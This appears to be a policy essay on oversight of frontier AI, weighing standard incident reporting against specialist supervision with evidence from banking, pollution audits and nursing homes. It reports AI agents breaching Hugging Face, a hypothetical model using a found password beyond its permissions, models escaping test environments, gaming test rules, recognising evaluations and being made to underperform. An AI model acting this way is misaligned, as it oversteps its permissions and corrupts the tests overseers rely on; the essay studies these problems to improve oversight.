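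This reflects poorly on SB 53 but only slightly weakens the case for standard reporting. The form failed because legislators set the threshold too high, and they could lower it. The subpoena shows that a state can demand information beyond what the reporting law provides. But Bonta's office knew to send it because Hugging Face had announced an attack and OpenAI had then admitted that the agents were its own. If the agents had broken in unnoticed, his office would have had no reason to ask.

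Singer and colleagues describe SB 53 as an attempt to trust companies to manage their risks while giving government the means to verify what they say. The text clearly relies on that trust but gives government only limited means of verification. They want California to strengthen independent assessment and ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. In September the state passed two laws on AI auditing. CBS News reports in *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* that one sets up a framework for independent audits and the other creates a register of auditors with rules on their independence.

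### Models that stay inside the company

Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which officials cannot demand the facts that would show that the law applies. This problem is most serious when nobody outside the company knows that a model exists.

Suppose a trading firm trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to do its own research, and never sells access to it. SB 53 requires a public report only when a company makes a model available to somebody else, so the firm does not have to publish one. If the firm is large, it must still produce a framework and quarterly summaries for California. But SB 53 has no register of developers, so if the firm does not send the summaries, officials who do not know about the model will not notice.

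The revenue threshold creates a second gap because it can exempt companies that keep their best models to themselves, the kind outsiders know least about. A start-up could raise $5 billion from investors, build a frontier model for its own use and sell nothing. With no revenue, it would not count as a large developer in any of the three states. It would not have to give them a framework or summaries, and they could not fine it for hiding an incident.

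Models used inside a company can also pose greater risks than those released to customers. Kwon and Casper point out that developers often give internal models fewer safeguards and wider access than the versions customers get. Such a model may be able to change the company's code, start training runs and direct other models.

New York narrows the gap with its disclosure statement. From January 2027, a large developer must have filed one to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement gives the company's name, offices, main owners and three contacts, and the company must renew it every two years. Failing to file costs $1,000 a day, on top of any other penalty. Officials therefore no longer have to find these companies themselves. Illinois will require a similar statement every year. Hadfield's proposed register would go further by recording models and the tests that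 developers had run on them.

New York's filing requirement still leaves three gaps. First, an official who suspects that a company has failed to file needs evidence of its computing power and revenue to prove it. Second, the requirement covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, so a company that develops its only frontier model in a Californian data centre and keeps it there need not file. Third, a filing must identify the developer but not its models. The statute makes one of the company's contacts responsible for "receiving inquiries" from the office, but does not say that the company must answer them.

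New York's office may be able to fix the last problem itself. Under the statute, a statement must contain all the information the office requires, so the office could try adding a line to the form for every frontier model in internal use and the date of its last risk assessment. A developer might object in court that the statute lists only names, addresses, owners and contacts. If the office won, it would get a list of internal models from every large developer in the state at very little cost.

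Officials know that the well-known developers exist, but not which models they are running. All three states require developers to describe in their frameworks how they review their safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but none defines "extensively". A model might begin as an experiment for ten engineers and end up writing most of the company's code without anyone deciding to deploy it.

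The quarterly summaries help only partly. They cover the company's own assessments and leave out the underlying test results and logs. Kwon and Casper note that neither the California nor the New York law gives officials an independent way to check whether a summary is accurate. Illinois's auditor could compare the summaries with the original assessments, but not before 2028.

The EU covers internal models less directly. The AI Act applies to systems that a company puts into service for its own use. Under a note in its preamble, a general-purpose model counts as being on the market once its maker has built it into such a system. Kwon and Casper conclude that, on this reading, the Act covers most models that companies use in their own operations, though not systems built purely for scientific research. They warn that these boundaries are untested.

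Even then, Kwon and Casper expect the AI Office to learn less about an internal model than about one on the market. The code requires a detailed report, including test results, when a developer places a model on the market. For a purely internal model, the office would mainly receive the company's framework, which describes its procedures in general terms. If the note in the preamble means what they think, the office could argue that the detailed report is due as well. It could also use its power to request documents, but it would first have to know that the model existed.

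### The borrowed password in California and Europe

In the invented case, a model under test used an old password to open another team's storage area, and an engineer noticed on day 4. The first three of SB 53's four categories do not apply, because nobody had tampered with the weights and nobody had been hurt. The fourth comes closer to fitting. Its exception for tests designed to provoke deception does not apply, because the test was about programming. But the company would have to decide whether using a password the model had found was a "deceptive technique", and whether it showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

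Most companies would answer no to both questions and would not report the event to the state. If the company answered yes, its report would be due by day 19, assuming the engineer's discovery counts as the company's. The report would give the date of the event, the company's reasons for thinking it qualified, a short description, and whether internal use was involved. The Office of Emergency Services could read the report, but SB 53 would not entitle it to see the log.

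The quarterly summary might mention the password, but only if somebody had treated it as evidence in a risk assessment, which is unlikely for a two-line note in a chat channel. A covered employee who thought the company was ignoring a serious danger could go to the attorney general, and SB 53 would protect her from retaliation. But she would need reasonable cause to believe that the danger was specific and substantial, or that the company had broken the act, and one borrowed password probably isn't enough.

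In the EU the company would probably not have to report the incident either. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers harms such as death, serious damage to property and disruption of critical infrastructure. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches, which signatories must report within five days, even for models they never release. A signatory would find it hard to avoid reporting a break-in at another company, but it could much more easily dismiss a file copied between its own teams as not serious.

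The code also requires the European company to assess risks throughout a model's life, so if its safety case relied on the model staying within its permissions, the incident should lead it to reassess. The AI Office could demand that reassessment, ask for the logs and, if the answers were inadequate, test the model. It could not do so on day 5, because nobody would have told it about the password. It might do so months later if, for example, it asked every developer to list cases where a model had used a password without permission. By making that request, the office would in effect be using its discretion to create a standard report.

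### Widening the definition of an incident

California may soon lower its threshold. In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the law. One idea was to count loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face breach, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that the results could be the basis for a special legislative session.

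The recommendations came out on 18 November, after dozens of incidents in which models had escaped their test environments. Hadfield was one of the expert advisers. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) says the recommendations would expand incident reporting. The state would also set baseline requirements itself instead of leaving them to companies, require independent testing during training as well as before release, and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown. None of this is law yet, and Congress might override it. A federal discussion draft in June would have suspended state laws on model development for three years, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026).

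OpenAI also supports a wider law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company as asking for a duty to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. That wording closely fits the Hugging Face breach. It would not cover the borrowed password, because the storage area belonged to another team in the same company. Legislators who adopted it would learn about models that had already reached outsiders, but not about earlier signs that a model would ignore its permissions.

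"Loss of control" might not cover the model's use of the password either. The model finished its task, and the engineer shut it out of the storage area as soon as she noticed, so a company could argue that it never lost control. A definition based on what the model did would be harder to dispute. It could cover, for example, any case in which a model uses a password, account or system that nobody authorised it to use.

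The volume of reports need not be a problem. If five developers each had 20 such cases a year, as in the earlier cost example, the state would receive about two reports a week. But if the definition also covered every attempt that a company's security had blocked, the number could rise into the thousands. Singer and colleagues note that California still has to decide, among other things, how to triage incident reports. The Office of Emergency Services could sort them by a fixed rule, such as whether the model had reached an outside system, but the borrowed password case would then rank last. To rank it higher, the office would need the power to ask the company for the log and somebody who could recognise why the case mattered.

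## Whether reports and tests can be gamed

With a wider definition of an incident, officials would learn of more cases like the borrowed password only if companies kept reporting them accurately once the figures had consequences. If a high count led to fines or delayed launches, a developer would have two ways to improve its figures without making its models safer overall, both of which economists have studied. It could move staff onto the work that officials measure and neglect the rest, or it could distort the figures.

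### Measured and unmeasured work

*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an agent, such as an employee, who divides effort among several tasks when the employer can measure the results of only some of them. One example is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. She is likely to spend more time on what the exam covers and less on encouraging curiosity, which it doesn't cover.

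A bonus for measured work leads staff to spend more time on it, and some of that time is taken from other tasks. If staff don't mind risky pay, the best bonus reflects the value of the measured work minus the value of whatever it displaces. Suppose an extra hour of exam practice is worth 5 to a school but displaces an hour of other teaching worth 4. The bonus should then reflect a gain of 1. If the displaced hour is worth 5 or more, the school should pay no bonus. This is how Holmstrom and Milgrom explain why an employer may pay a fixed wage even when it has a good measure of output and its staff would respond strongly to a bonus. The argument assumes that staff do some of the unmeasured work without a bonus, perhaps out of professional pride.

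In an invented example, a developer has 100 safety staff. Some do measured work, running the tests whose scores go to the regulator. The others do unmeasured work that no form records, such as reading logs for new kinds of problems. *m* people on measured work provide 3√*m* of protection and *u* people on unmeasured work provide 4√*u*, so each extra person on either task adds less than the one before.

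| Staff on measured work | Staff on unmeasured work | Protection the regulator can measure | Other protection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 64 | 18 | 32 | 50 |
| 64 | 36 | 24 | 24 | 48 |
| 100 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 |

The top row shows the best possible division of 100 people. A company that moves everyone to measured work raises the score the regulator sees by two-thirds without anyone lying, but its total protection falls by 40 per cent.

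But measurement can also help. A developer with nobody running tests would start with a total of 40, and moving 36 people onto tests under pressure would raise the total to 50. A company might also respond to pressure by hiring. If it kept 64 people on unmeasured work and recruited until it had 64 on measured work too, the total would be 56. The damage in the table therefore depends on the safety budget being fixed. That assumption is probably too pessimistic for a fast-growing company over several years, but more realistic over a few months, because experienced safety researchers are hard to find.

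A regulator worried about displacement could punish missing or false reports heavily and bad figures lightly, which would give the company less reason to aim for a score. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving easily measured work and hard-to-measure work to different people. A developer could, for example, give the people who read logs their own budget, which managers could not divert before a test.

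### German banks that judged their own risks

In the model, the measured figures are at least accurate. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) studied a case in which the figures became less accurate once regulators relied on them.

From 2007, German banks could use their own models to estimate how likely each borrower was to default within a year. The lower the estimate, the less capital the bank needed to hold against the loan. These estimates helped determine the risk-weighted ratios that Haldane and Madouros found uninformative about large banks.

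Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in the study adopted the new system, and they moved their loans over one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved the models. For several years, each of these banks therefore estimated default risk both for loans where the estimate determined how much capital it had to hold and for loans where it did not. Many firms borrowed from more than one bank, so Behn and colleagues could compare two estimates of the same firm's chance of defaulting in the same year, only one of which affected a bank's capital.

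The estimates that counted towards the capital requirement were 22 to 29 per cent lower, which reduced the requirement for a typical loan by 12.5 to 17.5 per cent. The simple averages for 2008 to 2012 show the same pattern.

| | Loans where the estimate set the capital requirement | Loans where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated chance of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, depending on the year | 2.1–3.0% | 1.9–2.6% |
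| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The banks charged higher interest on the loans they reported as safer, which suggests that they knew the risks. If the rules had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76 per cent.

Supervisors approved the better models first, so worse models do not explain the understatement in the portfolios that banks moved first. The understatement was also larger at banks that were short of capital and so had more to gain from it.

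Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud. A bank's estimate for an existing borrower did not suddenly drop when the loan moved to the new system, but the problem was worse in loans made just after the reform than in those made just before it. Banks seem to have lent more to customers whose risks their models missed, or stopped entering bad news into the models, so an investigator looking for altered figures might have found none.

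An AI developer asked to estimate the chance that its model will cause a catastrophe would have even more freedom than these banks. Researchers could eventually check the banks' estimates because borrowers default every year, but nobody will be able to check an estimate of a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe that way. Counts of past events are harder to game, although somebody still has to decide what to count.

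Outside comparisons may also help. The understatement was smaller for firms that had a credit rating from an outside agency, perhaps because supervisors could compare the reported risk with the rating. This evidence is weak because only 0.1 per cent of the firms had a rating. An AI regulator could create a similar comparison by asking each developer to run its safety tests on a rival's released model. The developer might exaggerate the danger of the rival's model, but a large difference between its results and the rival's own would show officials what to investigate.

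### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

If incentives lead companies to distort reports, a government can try changing those incentives. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that did this with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute had needed a yearly audit. Auditors measured pollution on three visits and filed the results in a standard format. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. There were safeguards on paper, including a ban on using the same auditor for more than three years in a row and loss of certification for auditors who filed false reports. But an audit often cost less than the measurements it required, so some auditors were presumably inventing readings.

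The experiment covered all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. Roughly half, chosen at random, came under a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, about $900, compared with the usual price of about $480.
3. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings.
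4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more.

At factories under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of readings for particulates (soot and dust) were over the legal limit. When engineers repeated the measurements, 59 per cent were over it. The auditors also reported 73 per cent of readings as just below the limit, while the engineers found only 19 per cent there.

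The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80 per cent. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come just from hiring better people. Factories under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest ones. Some misreporting remained, as auditors still placed 39 per cent of particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent when engineers checked. The reform did not make factories more likely to file audits, and about three in ten submitted none in a given year.

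The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depended on one another. An auditor whom the factory can dismiss has a reason to be lenient even if someone checks her work, and a higher fee alone might raise her income without making her reports more accurate.

This is the best evidence that a government can repair standard reporting without giving officials more discretion, because a lottery, a flat fee, random rechecks and a bonus formula are all rules. However, they worked under a regulator that was already willing to punish factories. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the water or electricity of about 10 per cent of them. Honest audits would probably have reduced pollution much less if factory owners had expected the regulator to ignore the results.

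Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would hire their own auditors and verifiers, which is the weakness that the experiment removed. Congress could instead assign them at random and pay them from a levy on developers.

Random rechecks would work for only some parts of a verifier's job. An engineer can return to a chimney ten days later and measure the same pollutants. A second team of AI auditors could draw 500 logs at random and check whether its count of unauthorised actions matched the first team's. But no recheck could show whether a verifier had been honest in judging a model safe enough.

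### Failing models that pass together

A company may be able to satisfy a badly designed requirement without improving anything, even when its auditors are honest. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) works out mathematically when this is possible.

Singh and colleagues imagine a regulator who can see what a model does but not how it works. A company pays a fee to enter the market, and how much it can then earn depends on its model's test results. The regulator wants entry to be worthwhile for companies whose models meet the requirement and unprofitable for the rest. Singh and colleagues prove that the regulator can arrange this only if every random mixture of failing results also counts as a failure. This condition is also sufficient, apart from a technical condition about borderline cases.

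Suppose, for example, that a law requires a model to refuse at least 70 per cent of dangerous requests about chemistry and at least 70 per cent of those about hacking. A company has two models, and both fail:

| | Chemistry requests refused | Hacking requests refused | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 55% | Fail |
| Model B | 55% | 95% | Fail |
| Each request sent to A or B at random | 75% | 75% | Pass |

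The company has improved neither model, but together they pass. This may be acceptable if lawmakers care only about average refusal rates, since the public does get a service that refuses 75 per cent of each kind of request. But the law has failed if lawmakers wanted to keep weak models like A and B off the market.

Lists of separate thresholds, which regulators like, usually have this flaw. A regulator could fail every result that a company could produce by mixing failing models. In this example, the two refusal rates would have to add up to more than 170. That closes the loophole but also fails an honest company whose single model refuses 75 per cent of requests on both tests. The regulator could instead set one threshold for the average of the two rates. But if the threshold stayed at 70 per cent, model A would pass by itself, despite helping with almost half of the hacking requests.

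The theorem applies only to regulators who judge a service by its outputs. An official who could see that the company was running two models could test them separately. She would need access but not discretion, because the law could require a separate test of every model.

### Models that recognise tests

A factory can game a pollution test by running its filters only on the day the auditor comes. A test of an AI model can mislead even when the developer wants an accurate result, because the model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

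In June 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, METR tried to estimate the model's 50 per cent *time horizon*. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* explains this as the time a person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR (2026) caught the model using solutions that the test's rules did not allow more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same way.

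METR's usual method, which counts such solutions as failures, gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR did not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of the 228 tasks in METR's test would take a person 16 hours or more.

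A law could have avoided the argument by fixing the scoring method in advance, but that would have hidden the uncertainty. If extra duties had applied to models with a time horizon above 40 hours, they would have covered GPT-5.6 Sol under either of the other two methods but not under METR's usual one. METR instead had to use judgement, and concluded from the long-term trend in AI abilities and other test scores that OpenAI had supplied that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

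*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), an OpenAI study, looked more directly at whether models behave in tests as they do in real use. It compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in a safety test and in similar real tasks. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), in 57 to 84 per cent of test cases, depending on the model, the models wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested. They wrongly wrote the same in 5 to 23 per cent of real cases.

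Surprisingly, all six models behaved worse in the test than in the real tasks, by 10 to 37 percentage points, possibly because many of them misidentified the test's purpose. When a model correctly identified the test as being about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61 per cent of the time, compared with only 23 per cent when it identified the test as being about resisting malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling them only that this was a test made no significant difference, but naming a purpose, whether right or wrong, did. The real tasks only roughly matched the test, and six models from one company is a small sample.

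A quick experiment on another company's model found a change in the opposite direction. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with tempting shortcuts, which it took in 34 per cent of runs. When the instructions added that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the figure fell to 7 per cent. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The author calls the work very tentative. If both findings are right, a regulator cannot correct for the problem by lowering every test score by a fixed amount, because some models behave worse in tests than in use and others behave better.

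Counting how often models mention a test may also understate how often they notice one. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that Claude Opus 4.6 could identify tests 80 per cent of the time but said it was being tested in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*. Anthropic has since looked for signs of test awareness inside its models as well as in what they write. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43 per cent of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, an automated judge concluded that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. The figure for three earlier models was between 32 and 36 per cent. cheema complains that Anthropic says very little about how the choices changed.

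A dishonest developer could also exploit a model's ability to recognise tests. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic acknowledges people could instruct a model to underperform in tests for dangerous abilities. The developer could then accurately report a misleading result to the regulator.

Better behaviour in later models can be hard to interpret too. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's bad behaviour was easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If later models behaved much better, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. It says ordinary testing before release cannot rule this out, and evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems. METR now proposes to examine whether a developer's training could be suppressing evidence of worse behaviour.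 A regulator could learn part of the answer from a standard form, for example by asking whether the company penalised the model in training for what it wrote in its reasoning. An expert would have to judge how much any such penalty had distorted the test results.

### Gaming an examiner

A company may find a supervisor's questions hard to predict on her first visit, but by the tenth it may know that she reads board papers closely, likes a well-organised risk register and never asks how alerts are handled at weekends. It can then produce excellent board papers and neglect the weekend alerts. Moving supervisors between companies, as the New York Fed does, means the company has to learn a new supervisor's habits.

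German supervisors had examined every model before a bank could use it to set capital, and banks had to check their models against actual defaults every year. The models still understated risk, most of all under the version of the rules that let banks estimate more of the figures themselves. The study shows that expert approval of a company's method gives limited protection if the company keeps control of the results. It doesn't show that supervisors should have less discretion, because the discretion in this case belonged to the banks.

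Random selection can also make checks unpredictable without any discretion. Suppose a supervisor can examine 4 of a developer's 20 safety activities each quarter. If she picks them at random, each activity has an 83 per cent chance of being examined at least once in two years. The company could neglect 16 of them without being caught if she always examined the same four. The engineers in Gujarat chose their rechecks at random, so they did not need to know which auditors were lying.

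A supervisor who writes a new test can keep it from the developer's staff, but the model may still identify it as a test. She would do better to examine a random sample of the model's past real work, and an agency could require the same kind of sample from every developer.

Her judgement is most useful when something in the sample needs explaining. If one of the logs contained the borrowed password, a recheck would show only whether the company had counted it, not why the engineer had let the test continue.

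Researchers know much less about how companies game examiners than about how they game reports, partly because standard reports leave evidence. Behn and colleagues could detect the banks' bias because Germany's central bank had collected the same figures on every large loan every quarter. If a bank charmed its supervisor in a private meeting, researchers would have no comparable figures to check her opinion against.

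## How accurate and consistent specialist judgement is

A supervisor can be wrong even if no company has charmed or misled her. She might read the log of the borrowed password carefully and honestly and still mistake a warning for a trivial slip. The case for supervision therefore depends on how often specialists get such questions right and whether two of them would give the same answer.

### When intuition deserves trust

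In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The situation must contain reliable cues to what will happen, and the expert must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. Kahneman and Klein had expected to disagree about experts but found that they mostly agreed. Klein had studied fire commanders, who often chose a good plan without comparing it with any other. Kahneman had once assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell who would do well, but results from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless.

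Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions. Some could detect a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, although at first they could not explain how. People who pick shares lack reliable cues, because if public information reliably predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it.

Feedback can also mislead. One doctor in the early twentieth century often correctly predicted which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid, but he was giving them the disease by feeling their tongues with unwashed hands. A supervisor with the power to delay launches could be misled in a milder way. If she holds back a model and no disaster follows, she may think she was right to delay it, even though no disaster would have happened anyway.

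Skill at one task often does not extend to another. Auditors who are good at checking how much customers owe may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Kahneman and Klein warn that professionals find it hard to recognize the limits of their skill, and that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

### Formulas against experts

Where cues are weak, a simple formula often predicts better than a professional. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a 2000 review by Grove, Zald and colleagues, found that formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Most of the predictions were in psychology and medicine, on subjects such as suicide attempts and throat infections. According to Kahneman and Klein, the formula was better in 63 of the review's 136 studies and the professional in 8, with no difference in the other 65.

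Much of the formulas' advantage comes from consistency. In a study Goldberg published in 1970, 29 clinicians used personality tests to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg then built a formula for each clinician that imitated how that person weighed the test scores. On new patients, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it copied. It used only knowledge the clinician already had, but it always produced the same result from the same scores.

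However, AI regulators could not simply replace their experts with formulas. Kahneman and Klein say that a formula needs the right list of variables, a measurable outcome, a body of similar cases, and conditions that don't change so fast that it goes out of date. It also has to be worth building. A formula for throat infections can meet these requirements, but one for AI catastrophes could not, because there are no past catastrophes from which to work out the weights. Somebody would have to guess them, so the formula would be expert judgement written down in advance.

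People tend to be better at gathering information than at combining it, so an agency could have supervisors interview staff, read logs and score each developer on a fixed list of questions, then use a formula to combine the scores. Developers with the same scores would then at least get the same treatment.

### Which parts of AI oversight qualify

AI oversight tasks vary widely in how well they meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions. The ratings here are a rough assessment, not the result of a study.

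| Task | Are there reliable cues? | Does the expert learn whether she was right? |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for ways out of a test environment | Yes, since many weaknesses recur from company to company | Quickly if she finds one, perhaps never if she misses one |
| Deciding whether a log shows an unauthorised action | Usually, if the company records who may use what | Often, if a second team checks |
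| Judging whether a test understates a model's abilities | Some, but they change with each model | Sometimes, if users later get more out of the model |
| Estimating the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe | Nobody knows | No |

Security testing comes closest to meeting the conditions. A tester who tries to break out of a closed environment knows within hours or days whether she has succeeded, and she can practise on many systems. But a failed attempt is less informative than a successful one, because it may mean either that the system is secure or that she overlooked something.

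Good security specialists have often seen basic neglect like that behind the Hugging Face breach, but nobody has comparable experience with models that adopt their own goals, which was the UN panel's other explanation.

In the invented case, the same specialist could say with authority that nobody should have left a working password in an old log. If officials asked her whether the model would break into a stranger's computer, she would be guessing. Both she and the officials might give that guess as much weight as her opinion on the password.

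Supervisors also get little practice when a handful of developers each release a few major models a year. They could get more by reading logs from past incidents whose outcome the trainer knows but they do not. They could also learn from one another. Researchers interviewed the nurses about particular babies, identified the signs they had been using, and turned these into a training programme for new nurses. Some of the signs had not yet appeared in the medical literature. An agency could do the same with whoever proved best at reading logs, and some of the signs that person uses might eventually become questions on the standard form.

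### Bias and scatter

A consistent rule can still be consistently wrong. Statisticians compare the two kinds of error with an equation:

*mean squared error = bias² + variance*

*Bias* is the distance between the judges' average answer and the truth. *Variance*, the square of the standard deviation, measures how widely their answers scatter around that average.

Suppose officials score an incident for seriousness, and the correct score, which they do not know, is 10. A rule gives it 7 whoever applies it. The rule has a bias of 3 and no variance, so its mean squared error (bias squared plus variance) is 9. Experts give the incident 9 on average, with a standard deviation of 2. Their bias is 1 and their variance is 4, so a single expert's mean squared error is 5. By this measure, a single expert does better than the rule, even though experts will often disagree with each other. If the standard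 deviation were 3, the expert's error would be 10 and the rule would be slightly better.

An agency can reduce the scatter by averaging several experts' opinions. If their mistakes are independent, averaging four opinions cuts the variance to a quarter of a single expert's. Averaging doesn't remove mistakes the experts share. If half of the variance comes from which documents the company happened to show the whole team, that half remains however many of the team's opinions the agency averages.

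| Experts averaged | Error if their mistakes are independent | Error if half the variance is shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 16 | 1.25 | 3.1 |

Most of the gain from adding experts comes from the first few. If the experts share mistakes, adding more cannot bring the error below 3, because the bias and the shared variance remain. An agency with four similar experts would probably gain more by giving each different documents, or by replacing one with someone trained elsewhere, than by hiring a fifth.

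The comparison also changes over time. Suppose a new rule has a bias of 1, which grows by 1 each year as the technology changes. Its squared error is 1 in the first year, 4 in the second, 9 in the third and 16 in the fourth. A single expert whose squared error stayed at 5 would do worse than the rule for two years and better from the third. Lawmakers could keep the rule's error below hers by rewriting it every two years, though they would pay the drafting costs each time. An expert's knowledge also goes out of date, so she would overtake the rule later than this example suggests.

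Squared error treats a false alarm and a missed danger of the same size as equally bad, and most regulators would disagree. A bigger difficulty is that calculating bias requires the correct answer, which nobody knows for many questions about frontier AI. Variance is much easier to measure. If an agency gives the same log to ten supervisors and their scores range from 2 to 10, it knows that some of them are badly wrong, even if it can't tell which ones.

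### Examiners who rate the same banks

American banking offers a rare chance to see whether officials applying the same rules reach the same conclusions. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, studied banks that state and federal examiners inspect in turn. Under a 1994 law, they alternate every 12 or 18 months, so a bank cannot choose which of them inspects it next. Each inspection ends with a rating that covers six areas, including the bank's capital, management and earnings. The types of bank inspected this way make up about 80 per cent of American commercial banks but hold only about 30 per cent of the industry's assets.

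Federal examiners lowered ratings about twice as often as state examiners did. The comparison was between ratings of the same banks, so weak banks choosing lenient regulators cannot explain the gap. The gap appeared in all six areas of the rating, even those that rely heavily on figures.

The banks reported more bad loans, more capital and lower profits under federal examiners, and some of these changes began before a scheduled federal inspection. Their published accounts therefore depended partly on an inspection schedule that was not public.

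The ratings do not show which examiners were right. States with more lenient examiners had more bank failures, and Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that tougher examiners reduced new lending. Both findings suggest that the state examiners were too lenient, but other differences between states could explain the results. The findings also do not establish whether supervision makes banks safer at all.

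In later work, the researchers linked the gap to how much weight each agency gave to the local economy and, to some extent, to differences in resources. Regulatory capture was an obvious possible explanation, because banks pay examination fees only to the state and the gap was wider for larger banks, which pay more. But the researchers found no support for self-interest as the explanation, including the hope of a job in the industry, so officials can apparently differ this much without being corrupt.

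The agency as a whole was lenient, not just individual examiners, so averaging the opinions of two state examiners would not have removed the leniency. This matters for the FRONTIER Act because if one private verifier were systematically more lenient than another, developers would have a reason to identify it.

Rotating verifiers would stop developers from choosing their own, but it would take a long time to show which verifier was more lenient. Agarwal and colleagues studied thousands of banks, whereas five developers submitting two reports a year each would produce only 50 reports in five years, or 25 for each of two verifiers. If one verifier failed 20 per cent of its reports and the other 10 per cent, the first would fail about five and the second two or three, and that difference could easily be due to chance. The government would learn more quickly if both verifiers examined the same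 developer independently and at the same time, but this would double the cost.

### Broad requirements in nursing homes

More precise rules may not reduce this disagreement between officials applying the same rules. *The Politics of Legalism*, Braithwaite and Braithwaite's 1995 comparison of nursing home regulation, found that Australian inspectors applied a short list of broad requirements more consistently than American inspectors applied a long list of detailed ones. This was despite the fact that a precise rule leaves less room for opinion. For example, an inspector has less to interpret when checking that a corridor is at least 1.5 metres wide than when checking that residents can move about safely.

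The Australian list had only 31 requirements. An earlier evaluation, *The Reliability and Validity of Nursing Home Services* (Braithwaite, Braithwaite and colleagues, 1991), ran 19 tests of whether the ratings were consistent and whether they measured what they were meant to. It found very strong support for the ratings' consistency, despite doubts about a few requirements.

Braithwaite and Braithwaite call this a "reliability paradox", because making one part of the law more reliable can make the law as a whole less reliable. Lack of time is one way this can happen. Suppose a rulebook has 500 precise requirements and an inspector can check 100 of them in a visit. Two inspectors who each pick 100 at random will have only about 20 in common. They might agree on all 20 and still write very different reports on the same home. With 31 requirements, both can consider the whole list.

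A long list of precise rules can therefore give inspectors more discretion than it seems to, because they have to decide what to check. Standard reporting avoids part of this problem because the company has to fill in every line of the form, but officials still have discretion over which lines to verify. An agency could deal with this by drawing one random sample of lines and checking the same ones at every developer.

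The result may not apply to AI. The two countries differed in more than the length of their rulebooks, so training or the conduct of inspections may explain some of the gap. Nursing home inspectors also visit many homes, can talk to residents, and probably share a sense of what decent care looks like. A broad requirement can produce consistent verdicts when people already agree on what it means, but AI specialists probably do not agree on what "manage risk adequately" means.

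A regulator needs judgements to be accurate as well as consistent. Inspectors could agree that a home was clean and cheerful and all overlook the same error with medicines. The 1991 evaluation found some evidence that the Australian ratings were accurate, but its tests of accuracy were limited.

### How often AI safety researchers agree

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested agreement among people much closer to those an AI agency might hire. They wanted to know whether AI models could judge safety research, and needed human opinions for comparison. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 research proposals written by an Anthropic model, with four researchers reading each proposal. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

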